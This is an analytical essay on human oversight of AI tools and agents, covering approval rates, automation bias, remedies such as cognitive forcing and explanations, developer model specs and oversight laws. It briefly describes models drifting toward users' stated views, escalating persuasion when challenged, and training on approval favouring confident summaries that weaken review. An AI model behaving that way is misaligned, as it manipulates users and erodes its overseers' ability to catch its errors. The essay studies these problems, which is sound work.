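The rate at which users approve an agent's requests would be hard to interpret, because careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same rate. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%. People also learn not to look after long runs of harmless requests, as they did with steady automation in the cockpit experiments. To get reliable evidence, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and count how many users refused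 them.

Permission requests also leave out what the user needs to check for many purposes. They can stop an agent from deleting a database, but an analyst who approves running a script learns nothing about how it weights the farms.

Insecure code raises a similar problem, because a program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker in. In a 2023 study at Stanford University, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used a model that is now several generations old, so the study is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of how secure AI-written code is today.

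More recent evidence covers code quality in general. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies to compare changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision, so not all of the gain reached the finished software. This could mean that agents produce worse code or that reviewers have become more careful with it. Either way, the reviewers did not simply approve everything. Unlike someone approving an agent's requests in the middle of a task, they were judging a colleague's finished change as a separate job.

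### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. An agent's mistakes can be serious and testing can't anticipate them all, so someone has to supervise it while it works. The supervisor must follow a long stream of actions and foresee their consequences while still pursuing the task the agent was meant to help with. This takes attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work. People keep those abilities by using them, and an agent gives them fewer chances to. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

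They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents on whether users approve of the agents' work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even harder.

In reply to objections, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They argue that clearer explanations wouldn't solve the problem either, because users rarely study explanations closely and can be misled by them. They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and training on human ratings can't produce them if the raters are no longer judging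 well.

Experiments suggest that people learn less when AI does the work. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test. The exception was developers who used it for explanations instead of handing over the work, although people who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a study with 573 participants, including a control group, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT and training in its use for data-science tasks outside their expertise. Consultants with ChatGPT did better on the tasks, but there was no evidence that they could answer technical questions any better without it afterwards.

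Both results concern people failing to gain a skill, but Mitchell and colleagues also claim that people lose skills they already have. The decline among Polish doctors after colonoscopy software was introduced is more relevant to that claim, though it has other possible explanations. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone reviews an agent's work.

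Anthropic's judgment-call trial supports the concern about oversight but not the explanation that users' skills decay. The analysts deferred to the agent within about an hour, far too soon for their skills to have decayed. They had the relevant statistical expertise but mostly didn't use it to question the agent, so preserving expertise would not have been enough. By contrast, the software companies' records show that reviewers raised more objections after agents arrived. The rising success rates in Claude Code sessions can't settle the matter, because a better agent could hide a decline in its users.

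Even if oversight does decline, the final work may not get worse. If agents make far fewer serious mistakes than people do, a less attentive analyst with an agent may still outperform a careful one without it. The comparison with the 11 volunteers is slight evidence for this. The harm would come from rare failures that only a skilled person could catch, and from choices such as the cooperative's, which no test can show to be wrong.

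A direct test would follow people working with and without agents for months and check at intervals how many planted errors they caught. It would need professionals willing to give up AI for that long, and METR has had trouble finding developers who will go without it for even part of their work.

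## Which ways of reviewing AI advice work

Most people in these experiments simply looked at the tool's answer and decided whether to accept it. An organisation can instead have people answer before the tool does, show them the tool's reasons or confidence levels, or give the tool only part of the job. Airlines also rely on training and a second crew member, but in the student flight experiments training prevented only some errors and a second person made no significant difference.

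A remedy that only makes people follow advice less often will look good in an experiment where much of the advice is wrong and bad in one where the advice is nearly always right. To judge a remedy, one needs to know how it affects decisions when the tool is right and when it is wrong, and how often the tool is wrong in ordinary use.

### When a person adds something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

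The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the advice. They cite an experiment in which the screen layout and the AI's accuracy were the same across three tasks.

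| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. On that assumption, people scored within five points of the best possible score on birds but 19 points below it on reviews, which fits the suggestion.

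Part of the divide needs no such explanation, though. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and they tend to stay fairly close to their own first view. Suppose advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time adds eight points to everyone's score. Someone who scores 80% alone rises to 88% and beats the AI, while someone who scores 60% gains just as much but still trails it at 68%. People in the meta-analysis gained more over their own unaided performance when the AI was the better of the two (0.74 standard deviations).

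*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, possibly because people were learning to work with AI. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them new. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure comes only from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

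Both analyses favour giving people and AI different parts of a job. In the first, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the second, dividing the work was associated with better results against both benchmarks. But researchers may mainly divide tasks that split easily, so this comparison between studies doesn't prove that dividing any given job would help. The Swedish screening trial is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to a process in which software decided how many radiologists read each mammogram.

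### Answering before the tool does

Cognitive forcing keeps the same division of labour but tries to improve the person's part. Someone who has to think before seeing the advice should have something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea on 199 people recruited online in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three out of four pictures.

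Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. These three requirements had similar effects, so the researchers combined their results.

| Picked the right ingredient | All pictures | Pictures the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% |
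| AI with explanation and forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It made no significant difference to accuracy overall. Judging from the table, this is apparently because forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the three-quarters of pictures the AI got right, and raised it by 19 points on the rest. If people kept behaving this way, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. Even then, it could be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

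People also gave lower ratings to the forcing designs that best protected them from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped everyone find the right ingredient, but only people who enjoy demanding mental work became significantly better at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a harder test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 people to judge whether recorded heart sounds were normal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's verdict before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could revise their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on nine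 of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none in the last block, where the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first of four blocks to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who answered before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Answering first therefore didn't protect them and may have made them less accurate, though the evidence that it did harm is weak. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but a simple test on the published averages for the last block alone gives about a 9% chance of a gap this large if the groups didn't really differ.

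People gave up correct answers they had already reached, although their unaided accuracy did not fall during the experiment. Their confidence in their own answers did fall, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. Each reversal was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree about a sound that must be either normal or abnormal, the doctor should think the AI is about 86% likely to be right.

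The participants failed to notice how often they disagreed with the AI. At those rates, a doctor should expect to disagree with the AI on about two recordings in ten. When the AI is always wrong, the same doctor disagrees on about eight in ten, which would almost never happen by chance with a working system. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and only 18 mentioned it when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

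A computer could easily keep that count, and a hospital could pool it across all its doctors. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction. But this works only if people record their own answer before they see the tool's. Asking for that first answer may therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve individual decisions.

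The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly when forcing works. The online participants also saw explanations, and their AI was wrong at a steady rate from the start. The heart-sound AI was accurate at first, then wrong every time. A real malfunction might look like this, but being wrong every time is an extreme case. Philosophers have proposed gentler ways to make people think. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recommends "reflection machines", which question users about their decisions, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt the tool, but it does not test either.

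### Reasons that persuade

Explanations can make a tool more convincing whether or not its advice is right, even though they are meant to help people follow its reasoning and notice mistakes. In the skin experiment with lay people, written explanations increased the influence of both right and wrong advice.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested written explanations of AI advice in a real screening process. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 of the ideas for improving health equity submitted to the MIT Solve programme. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the rest were non-expert community volunteers. Some worked without AI advice, some saw a verdict from GPT-4, and some saw the verdict with written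 reasons.

A version from 2026 compares the evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the AI's verdicts improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Evaluators who saw reasons were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, so they turned down more ideas that the experts would have advanced. The harm from explanations is less settled than the headline suggests, because the 2025 version found that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than alone.

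In Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, people who never saw the AI's verdict agreed with it 54% of the time, and people who saw it agreed about 75% of the time, whether or not it came with reasons. Roughly speaking, seeing the verdict persuaded nearly half of those who would otherwise have disagreed. Since adding reasons left overall agreement about the same, the reasons seem mainly to have changed which verdicts people followed, and an organisation that monitored only the agreement rate would have missed that change.

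The four experts' judgments about which ideas deserved another look are also only opinions, since nobody yet knows which ideas would have succeeded. An unusual idea could be good even if the experts, the evaluators and GPT-4 all rated it poorly.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigated why explanations mislead. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had counted toward the AI's answer. The researchers tampered with the data so that a 98% accurate AI was wrong half the time. On average, participants switched from wrong to right 0.6 times and from right to wrong once, so the advice lowered their scores by about three percentage points.

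Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Participants who held either belief more strongly switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. They conclude that explanations help people scrutinise advice but also encourage them to leave the judgment to the AI.

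The experiment only partly tests this plausible account of automation bias. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants reported their feelings of transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, so someone who had switched often might then say that the AI was competent. Explanations had only a weak link with switching from a right answer to a wrong one (a correlation of 0.105, which could easily be chance), and overall perceived transparency was linked about equally to good and bad switches. The results suggest that explanations may increase reliance in general, but they don't show that explanations made these decisions worse.

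Explanations can even replace the check they are meant to support. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of an AI's advice about hospital rotas, but the explanations didn't change how often they accepted the advice or make them more confident. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, the only place where they could have seen a conflict between the advice and the plan.

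### When checking is cheap enough

Explanations can still reduce overreliance in some cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier, but have no effect if it leaves the effort unchanged. In five experiments with 731 people, most of them using an AI to help solve mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve by hand but the explanation was easy to verify. On easy mazes they made little difference, because people could check the answer just as easily without them.

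Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, each error costs $20, and a check always catches it. A check is then worth $2 on average. If it takes five minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour, it costs $2.50, so a sensible reviewer will skip it. If an explanation points to the relevant figure and cuts the check to one minute, the check costs only 50 cents and becomes worthwhile. Three paragraphs of fluent reasoning don't lower the cost if the reviewer still has to find the figure.

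By this standard, the reasons given in the innovation experiment were poor explanations, because no evaluator can verify in a minute that an idea lacks promise. A link to the court decision a chatbot has cited is better, at least for confirming that the case exists.

As Dell'Acqua argued about recruiters, the better a tool is, the less reason people have to check it. If the tool in the example were wrong only 1% of the time, a check would be worth 20 cents, less than even the one-minute check costs. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that motivating people to oversee an AI may become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If an error could cost far more than $20, an employer has to make the check part of the job and pay for the time it takes.

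AutoAnalysis found that AI helped people more in studies where it explained its advice, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no such effect. The newer result may be due to the kinds of task for which researchers include explanations, or to language models now writing more useful ones.

### Showing how sure the tool is

People can read a confidence level with almost no effort and, in principle, use it to decide which pieces of advice to check. Instructor pilots who saw an icing aid's confidence level as it changed stalled less often than those who knew only the aid's average reliability.

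Tests of AI tools have been less encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the simulated AI's confidence was low, and this made no significant difference. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect of showing confidence. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more when that trust was warranted, but did not on their own improve people's decisions. They concluded that improving decisions also requires people to have knowledge the AI lacks.

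Confidence displays should help most where the person has a separate source of information, such as a pilot who can feel how the aircraft responds. Suppose a tool is confident in 80% of cases and right in 95% of those. In the other 20% it is right only 45% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 85%. A person who follows the confident advice and decides the other cases alone will score 91% if she is right on three-quarters of them. But cases that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too. If she is right on only half of them, she scores 86%, one point more than if she had copied the tool every time.

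### Tools that don't recommend

Another remedy is to have the user propose a diagnosis and the tool comment on it, without recommending one of its own. *Can Less Be More* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) compared such a system with one that recommended and defended a single answer. Eleven doctors and ten medical students used both on cases of broken forearms in children, and the system was wrong in every third case.

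The results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that only novices over-relied on the less automated system. With 21 participants, the difference between doctors and students was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.211), and the researchers rejected all their hypotheses. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the comparison. Its text subtracts scores on the less automated system from scores on the other, but the note under the table implies the reverse, which would mean that the students did better with less automation. The idea is reasonable, since someone with no good diagnosis in mind gives the tool little to comment on, but it still needs a proper test.

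### What the AI itself can do

A chatbot can provide many of these safeguards in conversation, without a special interface. It can say how sure it is, ask what the user thinks, make the case for another answer, or leave a question open.

Wording matters when a chatbot expresses doubt. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. Answers that began with first-person phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less inclined to agree with the system and improved their accuracy. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A chatbot must still reserve its hedges for the answers more likely to be wrong, because hedging every answer doesn't help people tell which ones to doubt.

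Asking for the user's view first is a form of cognitive forcing, so the mixed evidence on forcing applies. It can also bias the system's answer, because language models tend to drift towards what the user has said, whereas a captain who hears the first officer's opinion before giving his own can still think for himself. One sentence about earlier research was enough to shift the conclusions of the agents that tested for patterns in market returns. To offer an independent second opinion, a system would have to settle its answer before it processed the user's.

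Models can also err in the other direction. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, a professor at the University of Warwick and co-author of *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, who describes systems like GPT-4 as "escalating persuasion when challenged". A user who questions an answer to check it may then get a stronger argument instead of new evidence, and become more confident in the answer whether or not it is right.

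Reviewers can be shown arguments for both answers instead of only one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. *Confirmation bias* reports a less encouraging test, in which people knew that the model was usually but not always right. Seeing arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

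One likely reason for the difference is that Khan's judges knew nothing about the story, so almost any information helped. The experiment also marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the text, so the judges did not have to check that themselves. And when a model is usually right, a good argument for the other answer usually supports a wrong answer.

Declining to answer works best if the AI also withholds its prediction. In 2022 Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues studied a system that passed difficult images from a conservation project to people. The people did better when they knew that the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. A chatbot that says it doesn't know and then offers a guess may therefore lose much of the benefit of saying so.

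Some evidence also supports adapting the presentation of advice to the user. Shuai Ma and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely each person was to be right on a given case from how that person had handled similar cases, then used the estimate to decide how to present the AI's recommendation. Among 293 participants, this led to more appropriate trust in the AI than showing its confidence alone. The method allows for expertise that varies from case to case, as with a doctor who knows a lot about heart disease but little about skin conditions. A chatbot seldom has such a record and usually has to rely on users' descriptions of their own expertise, but people who know little about a subject may not realise it.

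### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that set out how they intend their models to behave, but these documents do not measure whether a model follows the rules or whether users make better decisions when it does.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude asks Claude to be calibrated, so that the confidence it expresses matches how likely it is to be right. It accepts that people will depend on Claude for some things, and asks whether they would endorse that dependence on reflection. Someone who wants a working program may be happy never to learn how it works, but a student may not be. The constitution compares healthy trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is appropriate only if the source is reliable and the trust would change if the source became unreliable. This is close to what researchers mean by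 appropriate reliance. By this standard, the doctors in the heart-sound trial had the wrong kind of trust, because it barely changed as the AI failed.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. They add that expressing uncertainty matters most where a mistake could do serious harm. The ranking discourages hedging everything, because a hedge makes a right answer less valuable.

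But a ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, compared with how much good a right one would do. If the two are equal, answering makes sense above 50% confidence. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%. The threshold for the same medical answer may be different for a doctor who will check it than for a patient who won't.

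The Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and tells it to point out problems with a user's plan while leaving the decision to the user. Its rule about dependence mainly concerns people who become isolated or emotionally reliant on a chatbot, and hardly covers a lawyer who has stopped looking up citations. Anthropic's document comes closer to addressing that problem by asking Claude to help people reason well and reach their own conclusions.

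Following such rules in every sentence may not protect a user's independence, because an honest, well-calibrated answer can still be the only one the user considers. In Anthropic's trial, the agent swayed most of the data analysts' choices without inventing or hiding any data.

A developer could test whether one of its rules helps by giving similar users the same model with and without that rule, on questions with known answers, and comparing their switch and hold rates. A rule requiring the model to express doubt, for example, may raise the hold rate but lower the switch rate. Whether that helps depends on how often the model is wrong, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each new model.

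## Laws that require a human reviewer

In some fields, governments decide how people must review a tool's output. European law requires that people be able to override certain AI systems, and it restricts important decisions made without real human involvement. American law exempts some medical software from regulation if doctors can check the basis for its advice. These rules rely on people to disagree with a tool when it is wrong, but in experiments people who could do so often don't.

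### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

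A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for failed oversight, calls Article 14 a capability standard because it requires that a person be able to override the system. According to the paper, regulators probably can't verify this ability. In an experiment it cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. That share doesn't show whether using AI increased errors overall. If the clinicians made 11 errors per 100 scans with AI, five would come from automation bias, but they might have made 20 errors without AI.

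Making overseers aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. In the student flight experiment, lessons about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. The power to override a system helps only if the overseer notices a problem. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment could reject the AI's output on every recording, yet most did not notice the AI was failing.

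For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by camera, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. But if the 30% are lookalikes who would fool anyone, the second checker will catch none of them.

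EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so the check may not apply in cases where a false match could lead to an arrest.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and policing, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement bodies.

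| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could keep using a hiring tool introduced in November 2027 for years without meeting Article 14.

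The regulation also weakened a duty on AI literacy that applies to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to help staff learn about it.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

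An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever decision a score implies. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

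The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also pointed to a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA could then refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

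Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court doubted that national law provided a valid exception, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

Under the ruling, the score's influence on a decision matters even when a person signs it, but the ruling sets no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. High agreement between decisions and scores wouldn't alone prove such reliance. Better evidence would come from giving loan officers similar files with different scores and seeing how often their decisions changed. The reasoning also depends partly on one company producing the score and another using it, so it is less clear how far the ruling applies when an employer scores its own applicants.

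### What counts as meaningful involvement

European data-protection authorities said in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant information.

Britain has since put a similar test into law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also lets organisations automate more decisions than before if they provide safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO notes that organisations have been inconsistent in how they provide meaningful involvement.

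Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, in hiring, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A recruiter who carefully reads a shortlist may therefore meaningfully review the applicants on it but not those the software has already removed. Edwin Coe's *AI and Recruitment*, a law firm's commentary, calls CV screening a textbook example of automated decision-making.

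Some guidance treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that human involvement is not meaningful. But even a perfect reviewer rarely overrides a good tool, so such guidance could encourage staff to reject correct advice just to show they are involved.

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, so the mammogram tools described earlier are not exempt. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

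The FDA issued guidance on these criteria in 2022 and replaced it in January 2026 with a new version of *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A reason for treating highly automated or urgent advice as more than support | A consideration in whether the professional can review the advice independently |
| Time-critical decisions | Software for them generally fails the third criterion | Urgency mainly counts under the fourth criterion |
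| A single recommendation | Generally makes the software a device | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Reviewing the basis for advice | Required | Still required |

Legal commentators describe the change differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and time pressure from the part about supporting a professional's decision. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* adds that time pressure reappears under the fourth criterion, because a professional may not have time to consider other information. The National Law Review notes that at least one passage still excludes time-critical software under the third criterion, possibly by oversight, and that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

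Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, since many earlier policies remain. That seems right for software used without time pressure, but developers of software for urgent decisions have gained some room to argue that their products are exempt.

The FDA doesn't check the accuracy of exempt software before doctors use it, on the theory that they can judge each recommendation themselves. But doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so, or may not recognise a bad reason. In the *JAMA* experiment, explanations showing that a biased model relied on irrelevant information helped clinicians only slightly.

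### Cigna's bulk denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to flag claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor could then sign off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

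Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, fairly inexpensive tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, though a denied claim can still leave the patient with the bill.

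This case differs from those in which users trusted a tool too much, because Cigna's process did not call for doctors to examine each claim. Warnings about automation bias or clearer explanations would therefore have changed little. If a mismatch between two codes is enough to decide whether a claim is payable, the company could openly automate the denial and make it easy to correct. If that decision depends on the patient, a doctor needs the file and enough time to read it.

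Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. One issue was whether Cigna could use PXDX this way under insurance plans that left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director.

Since January 2025, California has required a licensed health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary and barred insurers from leaving denials on those grounds to AI or other algorithms. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Arizona's wording addresses batch denials more directly. Under California's, a doctor who denies 50 claims with one click could say that a doctor had made all 50 decisions. Neither law sets a minimum review time. A minimum would be easy to enforce, but a doctor could meet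 it by leaving the file open without reading it.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, covering race, ethnicity and sex separately and in combination (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

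The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't cover its tool because its recruiters exercise enough discretion. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many were exempt.

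In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city's enforcement as ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

Even with better enforcement, the audit would test only the tool, not the final hiring decisions. Recruiters could still act on an approved tool's scores more readily for one group than another, as primary-care doctors apparently did with a skin-diagnosis tool that performed equally well across groups.

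### Do these laws protect bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that laws requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

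Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often don't realise how much a tool has influenced them. Police in London, for example, judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, partly because the judges kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

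The reviewer can also be blamed for decisions made higher up. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green thinks the companies and police leaders were more responsible because they had chosen to introduce an unreliable tool. So an agency can praise a tool as better than people, then point to human oversight when someone questions its safety.

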